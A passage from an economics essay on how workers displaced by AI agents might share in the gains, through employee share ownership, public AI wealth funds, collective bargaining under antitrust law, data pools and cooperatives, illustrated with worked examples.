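| 6 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |

Limits of six and two licences bring each person the same $30,000, but the limit of two destroys nine times as much value because it leaves far more useful work undone. Licence holders who considered only their rent would vote for a limit of four. The government would have to set the limit without knowing these figures, and the right limit would change every time agents improved.

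With six licences, firms and their customers lose $35,000 per person, and licence holders gain $30,000. If competition would otherwise have passed all the savings from agents on to customers, someone with average spending would lose $5,000 a year, and only people who spent less than average would gain. If firms would otherwise have kept the savings as profit, nearly all of the $35,000 would come from shareholders. Because a small minority owns most shares, the great majority of people would then gain from the licences. The case for making agents scarce is therefore strongest where firms face little competition, but in those markets a share of firms' profits could bring people the same money without leaving any agents idle.

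## Employee share ownership and stakes in AI companies

The objection that firms would buy their own agents does not apply to share ownership. If the bookkeeper owned part of a client's business and the client replaced her with a cheaper agent, the saving would raise the client's profit, and she would receive some of it whoever owned the agent.

However, a share pays only while the firm keeps the money it saves by using agents. If rival firms get the same agents and cut their prices, customers benefit instead, as they did when warehouses could choose between many robots. When a firm cuts jobs, the workers it lays off lose their whole wage but may own only a small part of the resulting profit.

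### Freeman's case for owning the firm

In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman settled on worker ownership after rejecting two alternatives. Unions could bargain for part of the gains from machines, but they had become weak in most rich countries. Governments could tax the owners and redistribute the money, but tight budgets and ageing populations limited what they could do. He preferred that workers hold shares in their own employer rather than other investments, because firms partly owned by their workers perform better on average.

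In *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, Freeman (2018) based the argument on three "laws of robo-economics". The first is that machines become better substitutes for people. The second is that they also become cheaper, which pulls down wages wherever people compete with them. The third is that whether people gain therefore depends on who owns the machines, as in his earlier thought experiment.

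By then Freeman doubted that employee ownership would be enough. Among American workers who owned shares in their employer, the median holding was worth 23 per cent of a year's salary. If those shares gained 5 per cent a year, the gain would equal about 1 per cent of salary. The average holding was worth 95 per cent of salary, because managers and other highly paid staff own much more. Freeman estimated that extending share ownership and profit-sharing to more workers might add about 5 per cent to the median income. He therefore also wanted workers to own shares across the economy, through pension funds and state investment funds.

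He urged governments to start while firms still needed people to put the new machines to work. This timing may be the part of his argument that matters most for bargaining power, because workers can demand shares in return for their cooperation only while firms need it.

### How an ESOP works

The most common American arrangement for broad employee ownership is the ESOP, a trust that holds shares of the employer for its employees. Suppose the owner of a firm with 100 equally paid workers wants to sell 30 per cent of it for $3 million. The trust has no money, so a bank lends the $3 million to the firm, which lends it to the trust. The trust buys the shares and sets them aside for the workers, who usually pay nothing.

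Each year the firm pays money into the trust, which uses it to repay the loan. The firm can deduct these payments from its taxable profit. As the trust repays the loan, it moves shares into the workers' individual accounts, usually in proportion to their pay. If it repays the loan in ten equal annual payments, then every year each worker receives shares that the trust bought for $3,000.

Workers gain full rights to those shares over time, a process called vesting. Federal law lets the firm choose between giving them full rights after three years and phasing the rights in, from 20 per cent after two years to 100 per cent after six. On the phased schedule, a worker who quits after two years with $6,000 in the account keeps $1,200. Because quitting would forfeit the rest, the worker has a weaker fallback in wage bargaining, as does a driver with a half-paid lease-purchase truck, though the worker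 would not leave with a debt. If a firm lays off a fifth or more of the plan's members, tax rules generally require it to vest the laid-off workers' accounts fully at once.

The trustee votes the shares, but in a public company, employees tell the trustee how to vote the shares in their accounts. In a private company, they have that right only for a few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of most of the business. The trustee elects the directors, who often chose the trustee. Replacing half the staff with agents is an ordinary management decision, so employees of a private firm would normally have no vote on it, even if the trust owned every share.

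Shares in a private firm can't be sold on a stock market, so the firm has to buy them back when a worker leaves, at a price based on an independent appraisal. Workers who retire start to be paid within about a year. If a worker leaves earlier, even because of a layoff, the firm can delay the first instalment for about six years and spread the payments over several more. An ESOP can therefore make a large difference to somebody's retirement but may do little for a 40-year-old who needs to replace a wage next month.

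The National Center for Employee Ownership, a non-profit that promotes these plans, counted roughly 6,500 ESOPs in 2022. They had nearly 15 million participants, including some who had left their jobs, and about $1.8 trillion in assets. Most of the plans belong to private firms, but most of the participants work for large public companies, where employees often own only a small part of the company. In Freeman's figures for 2015, which also include similar plans, employees held $286 billion of companies worth $1.4 trillion, or about a fifth.

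### Pay, wealth and jobs

Workers with a stake in their employer are better off on average. In *Employee Ownership and Economic Well-Being*, Nancy Wiefek (2017) used a national survey to compare American workers aged 28 to 34. Employee-owners' median household net worth was 92 per cent higher than that of other workers, and their median wage income was 33 per cent higher.

Workers with employee ownership also seem to have safer jobs. Freeman reports an average layoff rate of 2.3 per cent for these workers and 9.9 per cent for workers at firms without employee ownership, based on four national surveys between 2002 and 2014. He also cites Kurtulus and Kruse, who found that jobs at firms with ESOPs were more secure during the Great Recession and the previous downturn.

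The productivity gains are much smaller. Freeman cites a study by the consultancy Oxera, which used confidential British business records and found that share ownership raised value added per worker by about 2.5 per cent. O'Boyle and colleagues' statistical review of many studies found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and firm performance, which means that ownership accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance between firms.

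A small effect makes sense, because one worker's effort barely changes the value of their own shares. In the firm with 100 workers and a 30 per cent plan, a worker whose extra effort adds $1,000 to profit gets $3 of it. Ownership has to work mainly in other ways, such as by encouraging colleagues to support each other or managers to share more information.

In *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (2014), E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet used Census Bureau data to study what happened after American public companies set up ESOPs. Plans with less than 5 per cent of the shares benefited both employees and other shareholders at companies with a moderate number of employees. The effects were weaker at companies with very many employees, as one would expect from the $3 example.

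Larger plans had little effect on average, although some raised both productivity and pay. Kim and Ouimet attribute the small average effect to companies' reasons for creating the plans. Some companies were short of cash and gave workers shares in place of wages, and others wanted a friendly block of votes against a hostile takeover. A bigger stake therefore does not necessarily leave workers better off, since they may have paid for it with lower wages.

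None of these studies assigned ownership to firms at random. A profitable company can more easily afford both an ESOP and high wages, and people who plan to stay in a job for years may look for employers that offer shares. This is a serious problem for Wiefek's wealth figures and for the layoff rates, which compare different people in different firms. Following the same company before and after it adopts a plan, as Kim and Ouimet did, controls for permanent differences between companies, but managers may still adopt plans when they expect good years ahead.

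Freeman accepts that firms that chose employee ownership without much encouragement probably had the most to gain from it. He would expect smaller benefits if a government used tax breaks to persuade other firms to adopt it.

### A bankrupt airline and a grocery chain

United Airlines was the most prominent test of majority employee ownership. In 1994 its pilots, machinists and non-union staff accepted lower pay and less generous work rules in exchange for 55 per cent of the parent company, but the flight attendants did not take part. Despite this majority stake, employees got only three of the twelve board seats, along with the power to block some major transactions. Management continued to run the airline.

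In the summer of 2000, while negotiating a new contract, many United pilots refused to work overtime, and the airline cancelled thousands of flights. The pilots won immediate raises of more than 20 per cent. As shareholders they bore part of the cost of the disruption, but the raises were worth far more to them. They won because United had nobody else to fly its planes, and that would have been true even if they had owned no shares.

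The trustee began selling the employees' United stock in the autumn of 2002, when it was already worth very little. United filed for bankruptcy that December and later cancelled its old shares. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, and in 2005 United ended its pension plans. The federal insurer made up only part of the shortfall. The attacks of September 2001 and a recession had hurt every large American airline, so employee ownership did not necessarily cause the bankruptcy. But it meant that the same event cost people both their wages and their savings.

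Blasi, Kruse and Markowitz, whom Freeman cites, estimated that workers should limit this danger by keeping no more than 10 to 15 per cent of their assets in their employer's shares. Freeman thinks this may be too cautious because firms with employee ownership are less likely to fail. AI could weaken that argument. If a competitor starts using much better agents, an accounting firm might have to cut jobs just as its shares lose most of their value.

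The grocery chain WinCo Foods has done much better. Its employees bought a majority of the company from the founding family through an ESOP in 1985, when it was called Waremart. By 2014, according to *Forbes*, more than 400 of its ordinary employees had accounts worth over $1 million. WinCo's workers received shares in addition to their wages, whereas United's workers had taken pay cuts for theirs. The chain also grew for decades in a steadier business than air travel. WinCo shows that shares can make shelf-stackers wealthy if they stay for many years at a firm that keeps growing, though a single success does not prove that majority ownership pays.

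### A 30 per cent share of the saving

If the firm with 100 workers pays each of them $60,000 a year, replacing 50 of them with agents that cost $1 million a year in total saves $3 million in wages and raises profit by $2 million. A 30 per cent share plan receives $600,000 of that, or $6,000 for each of the original 100 workers. The 50 who stay then receive $66,000 a year from the firm, while the 50 who leave receive $6,000.

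This calculation favours the workers who leave, because it assumes that the firm pays out the whole profit every year and that they keep their shares. An ESOP would normally buy them out. If investors expected the $2 million to last forever and wanted an 8 per cent return, each worker's part of the extra value would be $75,000. A permanent income of $60,000 a year would be worth $750,000 on the same terms. The buyout would also leave out some of the extra value if the appraiser valued the shares before the savings became clear.

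Full ownership would help more, especially if the displaced workers could find other jobs.

| Yearly income per worker | 30% plan | Workers own the whole firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the firm | $66,000 | $80,000 |
| Leaves and finds a job paying $40,000 | $46,000 | $60,000 |
| Leaves and finds no work | $6,000 | $20,000 |

Even when the workers own the whole company, replacing half of them with agents makes the group $1 million a year poorer if those replaced find no other work. The group loses $3 million in wages and gains $2 million in profit. The other $1 million goes to the suppliers of the agents, which cost $20,000 a year for each job they replace. Outside shareholders gain as long as that cost is below the $60,000 wage, but the workers as a group gain only if those who leave can earn more than $20,000 elsewhere.

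Workers who controlled the firm might therefore turn down agents that outside shareholders would buy. If nobody knew who would have to leave and other jobs were scarce, each worker would face an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $40,000, and most would probably vote no. But if the 50 who would stay knew this in advance, each would gain $20,000 by voting yes, so a vote protects a worker only when enough colleagues are also at risk.

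Shares without such a vote raise a worker's income but not her wage, just like the earnings of an agent that works for other customers.

### Why shares might not stop firms from automating too much

When firms replace workers, they may also lose customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models several identical firms that sell to the workers in their industry. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but all the firms share equally in the loss of that worker's spending. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best even for the firms' owners as a group.

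With N firms, each firm chooses to automate this share of its jobs:

share automated = (saving per job − lost sales per job ÷ N) ÷ difficulty of automating

If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximise joint profits, they would count all the lost sales rather than only 1/N of them.

In an example industry of seven firms, each worker earns $60,000 and an agent costs $20,000 per job, so replacing a worker saves $40,000 before the cost of fitting the agent into the firm. That extra cost rises from nothing for the easiest job to hand over to $50,000 for the hardest. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each replacement therefore costs the industry $21,000 in sales, of which the firm responsible loses only $3,000. Each firm automates 74 per cent of its jobs, while the firms' joint profits would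 be highest at 38 per cent.

Now suppose a law requires the firms to share their profits with workers. When sales fall, the payments to workers also fall and they buy even less, so each firm feels somewhat more of the damage it does. In the formula, this replaces N with a smaller number:

N − (share of income that workers spend in the industry × share of profits they receive × (N − 1))

| Share of profits that workers receive | Jobs each firm automates |
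|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 30% | 73.1% |
| 100% | 69.5% |

Even if workers received all the profits, the firms would automate nearly twice as many jobs as would maximise those profits. They would automate the profit-maximising number only if workers also spent all their income in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job. In this example the tax would be $18,000 per job, equal to the sales that the other six firms would lose.

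They also conclude that no firm would share its profits voluntarily. In their model, a dollar paid to workers brings back only 50 cents in sales to the industry and about 7 cents to the firm that paid it. Yet Freeman reports that 45 per cent of private-sector workers in 2014 had shares, options or some form of profit-sharing. Real firms have reasons to share profits that the model omits, including tax breaks and the hope that staff will work better or stay longer.

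Excessive automation depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, given evidence of large, lasting income losses after past layoffs. Their basic model also assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. They relax both assumptions in extensions and still find too much automation, although flexible wages can delay it.

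The result applies to shares as a source of income. Workers in the model receive profits, but every firm still automates as much as its own profit justifies. The model does not include a firm whose workers could vote to keep jobs at the expense of profit, like the worker-owned firm in the previous example. Such a firm might automate less, but it would still lose sales if its six competitors did not also automate less.

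### Sanders's fund

An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) covers only a firm's own employees. A company that starts with ten people and thousands of agents would have ten employee owners, no matter how much work it took from other firms. The 2026 proposals would instead give a stake to the public, including people who have never worked for an AI company.

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in new shares, on companies whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. The government would then hold half of each company through a sovereign wealth fund. If a company later issued more shares to others, it would owe the fund enough new shares to keep the fund's stake at half.

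The fund would provide both income and votes. Under the bill's U.S. Senate text, Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments to people and on needs such as housing and health care. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders estimated first-year dividends of about $1,000 per person. Payments to roughly 343 million people would total about $343 billion. To cover that with 5 per cent of its value, the fund would need shares worth almost $6.9 trillion, and the companies would have to be worth twice as much.

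The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. A company would need to pay dividends worth 5 per cent of its market value every year, to its private shareholders as well as to the fund. Large technology companies typically pay much less, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable. Congress would also have to approve the spending. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025.

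A seven-member commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. Its directors could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit without facing lawsuits. They might, for instance, oppose the sale of an agent that would eliminate a whole occupation. But each such decision would probably reduce the dividends meant to support people who had already lost their jobs.

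Roll Call said the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Five per cent of OpenAI

The stake that Altman discussed with the Trump administration would be much smaller. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks to hand over 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Other leading AI companies would also contribute 5 per cent, and a government fund would pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska's does. According to the report, a deal would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's competitors would take part.

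A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, divided equally among Americans, would be worth about $124 per person. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value a year, as Sanders's would, each person would receive about $6 a year. Even if the participating companies were together worth ten times as much as OpenAI, the annual payment would be only about $60.

The report did not say whether the government would vote its shares. When the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar deal with OpenAI would give the public income but hardly any influence.

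### Anthropic's fund and Musk's shares

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published in October, promised 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The company has since transferred 846.84 million shares, according to a November report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) gives an offer price of $83 for the company's stock market listing that month. At that price, the transferred shares were worth about $70 billion. The board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises by half.

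That would be about $205 for every American, but nobody has a right to any of it. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it might make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups directly, and gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem the fund could address. In October it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported. A displaced bookkeeper might one day get a payment, but the fund gives her no vote in the company.

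Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. He then promised to give every child in America one of his shares in SpaceX, his rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. Burleigh (2026), in *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares*, calculated that this would mean 72 million shares worth $146.03 each, or about $10.5 billion. Musk said he would give the shares in 2027 and that they would be the first of many, but gave no further details.

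A child who received a share would own it personally, which neither Anthropic's fund nor the OpenAI proposal offers. The gift would still be too small to live on. Even if the price rose tenfold, the share would be worth $1,460, a little more than a week's pay for someone earning $60,000 a year. Any votes that came with the shares would have very little influence, since all 72 million together would equal about 1.5 per cent of the shares Musk already owns.

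| Proposal | Status | Income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Bill introduced in June 2026 | About $1,000 per person a year, by his estimate | Yes, through a public commission with half the shares |
| Government stake in OpenAI | Early talks reported in July 2026 | About $6 per person a year if it paid out 5% | Undecided, and at most about 5% |
| Anthropic's fund | Shares transferred in November 2026 | Possible payments to groups the company chooses | None for the public |
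| Musk's SpaceX shares | Promised for 2027 | One share per child, worth about $146 in October 2026 | Too few to matter |

### Whose profits the public would own

All four proposals concern companies that make or supply AI. When the firm in the earlier example replaced 50 workers, it paid $1 million to suppliers of agents and kept $2 million itself. The suppliers also had costs to cover, so their profit was less than $1 million. A fund that owned half of every AI company would get part of that profit and nothing from the firm that cut the jobs. If suppliers compete hard and agents become cheap, even more of the gain will go to the firms that use them or to their customers. (A grant of computing power has the same limitation, because its value also depends on what suppliers can charge.)

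Freeman's broader approach would cover both the companies that supply AI agents and the firms that use them. He points to Sweden, which requires workers to invest 2.5 per cent of their pay in funds on top of the ordinary state pension. At that rate, a worker earning $60,000 a year would invest $1,500 a year. If the fund grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would hold about $100,000 after thirty years and could pay out $5,000 a year without shrinking. A worker replaced by an agent after ten years would have only about $19,000, which is less than four months' pay.

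## Bargaining together as owners of agents

Ana and Ben, the two bookkeepers in an earlier example, earned 15 each when they dealt with their firm separately and 50 each as a bloc. Employees may form such a bloc by joining a union. But if Ana and Ben ran separate businesses that hired out agents, agreeing on prices could break competition law. Workers who become owners may therefore lose the right to refuse a deal together, which is often worth more to them than refusing alone.

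### The American labour exemption

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and victims can sue for three times their losses. Employers soon used it against workers. Unions were the defendants in twelve of the first thirteen successful lawsuits under the act, according to the Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*.

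Congress passed laws in 1914 and 1932 to protect unions. Under the resulting labour exemption, a group may refuse to work if it genuinely represents workers and the dispute is about pay or working conditions. The group must also act in its own interest and not team up with a business.

Employees clearly qualify for the exemption, but self-employed people who own equipment often do not. In 1942 the Supreme Court denied it to fishermen on the Columbia River who were trying to force exclusive contracts on canneries. The fishermen owned or leased their boats, and some hired crews. In 1949 the Court ruled against garment contractors who supplied mostly labour but did the stitching on their own machines. Many people who work with an agent would also fit the description of those contractors.

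### The jockeys of Puerto Rico

A strike at Puerto Rico's only racetrack led to the most important recent ruling. Horse owners hired jockeys race by race. Since 1989, they had paid them $20 a ride, about a fifth of the mainland rate, plus a share of the prize money for a top-five finish. In 2016, 37 jockeys refused to race for three days. The racetrack and the horse owners sued, and a district court held that the jockeys could not use the exemption because they were independent contractors. It ordered the jockeys, their spouses and their association to pay $1.19 million.

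In 2022 a federal appeals court reversed that decision. The opinion, *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico, Inc. v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, Inc* (reproduced on FindLaw), holds that the exemption applied because the dispute was over "compensation for their labor", whether or not the jockeys were employees. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had argued that the exemption does not cover contractors.

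The ruling binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states. Elsewhere the law is uncertain. The traditional reading protects only employees, and other courts may not follow the new one, according to PYMNTS's *Antitrust & Gig Workers* (2026). The FTC adopted the jockeys' rule in its 2025 statement, but companies can still sue. Andrew Ferguson was one of two commissioners who dissented from the statement, according to MLex's *US FTC Republicans say statement on labor antitrust exemption 'senseless'*. He now chairs the agency.

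Even the FTC's generous reading would not help many agent owners, because it does not protect people who want a better return on their capital rather than more for their labour. The FTC cites truck owner-operators who hauled steel and lost in court in 1970 because they were seeking more profit from their equipment, not a raise for the driver.

Estreicher and Samuel (2025), in *Labor's Antitrust Immunity for Independent-Contractor Workers*, think the jockeys' rule is too broad, since it could cover disputes over executives' pay. They would instead base the exemption on what a person brings to the job. Someone who brings mainly labour, perhaps with a car or a hammer that is also useful at home, should have the exemption. Someone who invests in special machinery, hires assistants or sells to several buyers looks more like a business. They reason that such people can resist a bad offer in other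 ways, such as by taking their equipment to another customer, though they accept that an investment can also tie a worker down. Lease-purchase truckers are an obvious example of workers tied down by an investment.

By these standards, owning a laptop wouldn't weaken the bookkeeper's claim to the exemption, but having twelve clients would. Her claim would also weaken as her agent took over more of the work, because her fees would increasingly be a return on an asset. The owner of a self-driving taxi who stays at home sells no labour. If Cybercab owners jointly withdrew their cars until Tesla cut its commission, the exemption probably wouldn't protect them, even though each would be nearly powerless alone.

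### Permission from a state

Drivers for Uber and Lyft also own their cars, but they have found another route to collective bargaining. In 2015 Seattle passed an ordinance that let them bargain as a group. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that competition law could still apply to the scheme. But as the labour-law blog OnLabor explained, state governments could still authorise a similar one. A state can shield an agreement from federal competition law if it clearly permits the agreement and actively supervises it.

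Massachusetts voters approved such a law in 2024, and in May 2026 the state certified a bargaining unit of nearly 70,000 drivers (Campbell, 2026, *Mass. Gig Union Approval Tees Up First-Of-Its-Kind Campaign*). Federal labour law excludes contractors and normally has workers choose a union one workplace at a time. The employment law firm Littler explains that Massachusetts drivers instead choose a single union for the whole state, and it expects a court challenge. California passed a similar law in 2025 for its roughly 800,000 drivers.

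A state could do the same for people who own agents, but it would have to decide whose prices deserve protection. Higher pay for drivers comes partly from Uber, but if every bookkeeper in a town agreed to charge $200 a month more for an agent, the town's shops would pay the increase, and many shopkeepers earn no more than a bookkeeper does.

More workers may soon need such laws. In November 2026 the US Department of Labor issued a final rule on who counts as a contractor under wage law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed it, saying that employers could now hire contractors "with confidence". The rule doesn't cover competition law, but anyone who moves from employment to contracting exchanges a secure right to bargain collectively for an uncertain one.

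### The European guidelines

The European Commission made a similar distinction in guidelines it adopted in September 2022. The guidelines let self-employed people who work alone negotiate together if they get at least half of their work income from one client, work alongside that client's employees, or work through a digital platform. The Commission also promised not to act against joint negotiations with a client that has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million.

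The bookkeeper's independence again puts her at a disadvantage, because she has less freedom to combine with others than a freelancer who depends on one large company. If her twelve clients pay her equally, each provides at most a twelfth of her income, and a shop with three employees is too small for the Commission's promise to apply.

The guidelines can cover people who use tools in their work, such as a musician with an instrument, but exclude those whose business is only to make money from an asset, such as a landlord renting out a flat. A bookkeeper who works with her agent is closer to the musician, while someone who leases an agent to a warehouse and does no work with it is closer to the landlord. A separate EU directive, which member states had to put into effect by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. Those who prove it can bargain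 collectively without relying on the guidelines.

### Putting agents in a union contract

Employees who bring their own agents to work could bargain over them through an ordinary union, as truckers have done with their trucks. In 1959 the Supreme Court stopped Ohio from using its competition law against a Teamsters contract that set a minimum rent for carriers to pay drivers who used their own trucks. The union feared that carriers would otherwise pay so little for the trucks that these drivers would have to cover the costs out of their wages, which would lower all drivers' pay. A union of accountants could likewise demand a wage for each employee and a separate fee for any agent she brings.

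If talks failed, the members could withhold their labour and agents, and refuse to let the firm record their work. Video-game performers won a similar right in 2025, after a strike of more than ten months. During a strike, their new contract lets them suspend their consent for studios to generate new material with their digital replicas. Without that term, a studio could use a copy of a striking performer's voice in her place.

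The contract binds only the employers that signed it. A studio that hasn't signed can hire non-union performers or generate a voice from scratch, and an accounting firm could rent a standard agent. The union would also have to choose how to share the money. A flat fee for every agent is simple and helps keep the group united, but it gives little to a member whose agent is much better than the rest, and she might do better bargaining alone.

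### Licensing records through an intermediary

A data intermediary would license its members' records to AI companies and pay the members. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes this for journalists, researchers, online communities and many other groups. They would pool their information, try to stop AI companies from training on it without a licence, and negotiate over its uses as well as its price. The paper treats competition law as perhaps the most basic obstacle. It recommends that regulators declare such pools lawful, but acknowledges that a powerful enough pool could become a harmful cartel.

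Matt Prewitt, who co-wrote that proposal, argues in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (2025) that successful examples are so rare because an intermediary that simply follows each member's wishes has no leverage. Like a union, it must sometimes overrule individuals for the good of the group. Workers may resist this, since those in Cullen, Li and Li's survey much preferred individual ownership of their data to joint ownership.

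Songwriters have licensed their work jointly for over a century. ASCAP, an American society of composers and publishers, once controlled most of the popular songs on the radio. When it demanded much higher fees, broadcasters set up a rival, BMI, and from January 1941 the networks played BMI's songs and tunes that were out of copyright. After ten months ASCAP settled for a lower rate than stations had paid before. A settlement with the government that same year also limited how it could license songs. It must now license anyone who applies, and a court can set the fee if the two sides cannot agree. A data intermediary under similar rules could collect money for its members, but it could not withhold their data.

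### How much of the supply a pool needs

ASCAP lost because the stations could get music elsewhere. Records for training an AI are even easier to replace if many people know roughly the same things. Suppose 100 bookkeepers have similar records, and an AI trained on all 100 sets would be worth $1 million to a firm. Trained on one person's records, it would be worth $400,000; on five people's, $600,000; and on twenty people's, $850,000. If the firm can freely use the records of everyone outside the pool, and the two have equal bargaining strength, the pool gets half of what its refusal would cost the firm.

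| Members of the pool | Value of an AI trained on outsiders' records | Firm's loss if the pool refuses | Payment per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $950,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| 80 | $850,000 | $150,000 | $938 |
| 95 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $2,105 |
| 100 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |

A pool with half the bookkeepers gets a twentieth of what a complete pool would get. But even a complete pool is fragile, because the firm could offer one member $50,000 for her records, ten times her share. With those records it could train an AI worth $400,000, so the others' refusal would cost it only $600,000. The remaining 99 would get $300,000 between them, and the firm would save $150,000 even after paying the defector. A single defector can do more damage here than in an ordinary strike, because her records could train an agent to do everyone's job, while a strikebreaker can do only one person's.

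Material the firm already has weakens the pool in the same way. If its existing recordings would give it an AI worth $900,000, even a pool of all 100 bookkeepers can cost it only $100,000 by refusing, and each gets $500. Synthetic data (examples generated by an AI) would have the same effect if it were good enough. It may be good enough for matching invoices, where a computer can check the answer, but it is less likely to reveal recent local news, such as a builder's quarrel with his bank.

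Old recordings were a problem for American musicians in 1942, when their union stopped members from making records for the big labels. The labels released recordings they had stockpiled before the ban, reissued older ones, and recorded singers with choirs instead of bands, because the union did not cover singers. Frank Sinatra's "All or Nothing at All", which got little notice when he recorded it in 1939, became a hit in 1943. But audiences wanted new music, and the stockpiles ran down. Decca gave in after about a year, and the two largest labels after more than two years. They agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund that hired musicians for free concerts.

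The musicians won because their product went out of date and nearly every professional player belonged to the union. A pool of bookkeepers would likewise bargain best if its knowledge soon went out of date. The pool would need a way to support its members while the firm relied on the data it already had.

A pool could also improve its fallback by using the records itself. Prewitt suggests that an intermediary with unusual data could train an open model to compete with the leading ones in a narrow field, and imagines a country's public hospitals doing this with their patients' records. If the 100 bookkeepers could earn $300,000 from a model of their own, they would get that much plus half of the remaining $700,000, or $6,500 each. But they would need customers for the model if the talks failed.

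### A cooperative that finds its own customers

A cooperative could own the agents, deal with the customers and pay the proceeds to its members. Competition law is less of a problem here, at least in the United States. A business may set its own prices, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that a genuine joint venture between companies that otherwise compete may do so too. The members would have to actually merge their work and share costs and risks. If they only agreed on a price list and called themselves a cooperative, they would still be fixing prices. Since 1922, American farmers have had an exemption that lets them sell through cooperatives, and agent owners could ask Congress for a similar one.

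The Drivers Cooperative, which launched a ride-hailing app in New York in 2021, shows what members might gain. It charged drivers a 15 per cent commission. A driver who collected $50,000 a year in fares would keep $42,500, compared with $37,500 if a platform took 25 per cent. The extra $5,000 comes out of the platform's share, so passengers need not pay more.

But drivers get this only if they have passengers. The cooperative later reported more than 9,000 drivers, but it had far fewer customers than Uber, and many members kept driving for the big apps. It found more opportunity in trips that organisations book in advance, such as rides to medical appointments. A sister cooperative that started in Colorado in 2024 promised drivers 80 per cent of each fare. Neither has been large enough to force Uber to pay its own drivers more. If such a cooperative refused to serve a customer, the customer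 would use another app.

A bookkeepers' cooperative would have the same weakness, but it could save its members a lot of money. In an earlier example, a bookkeeper spent $12,000 a year on setting up, updating and checking her agent. If 200 members shared an agent that cost $200,000 a year to maintain, each would pay $1,000. They could also cover for each other and learn from 2,400 clients instead of twelve. Competition would eventually force members to pass much of the saving on to clients.

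The members would have to decide how to share what was left. If the cooperative paid people according to the clients they looked after, someone whose work the agent had taken over would get nothing. If it paid everyone equally, members with loyal clients might take them elsewhere. As a compromise, it could pay for work first and divide the remaining profit equally. That would give displaced members a small income, but only as long as the others were willing to keep them as members.

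### Bargaining over how a firm uses AI

Workers might gain more from a say over their employer's agents than from owning agents themselves. In the example of the firm with 100 workers, replacing 50 of them raised profit by $2 million a year. If those 50 found other jobs at $40,000 a year, they would lose $1 million a year in total. If the firm needed the workers' agreement and the two sides were equally strong, the workers would ask for $1 million a year to cover the loss, plus half of the remaining $1 million gain. That $1.5 million would give each person who left $30,000 a year. With the new job, each would have $70,000, compared with $46,000 under the 30 per cent share plan.

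If the 50 could find no other work, they would lose $3 million, which is more than the firm would gain. No payment would then be acceptable to both sides, so the workers would keep their jobs. Nobody in this example owns an agent or shares. The result depends entirely on the firm being unable to go ahead without the workers' agreement.

Few American workers have that power. A unionised employer must usually negotiate over such changes, but if talks reach a deadlock it can often impose its last offer, leaving the union only the option to strike. Firm promises in a contract are more useful than this duty to negotiate. The dockworkers' contract for the US East and Gulf coasts, which members ratified in February 2025, bans fully automated port equipment until 2030. In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that the news outlet Politico had broken its contract with journalists by introducing AI tools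 without the required 60 days' notice.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) reports that unions have also won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes a legal requirement for employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult, or even negotiate with, their staff about it. Consultation alone would not have produced the $30,000, because the firm could have listened to its staff and then gone ahead anyway.

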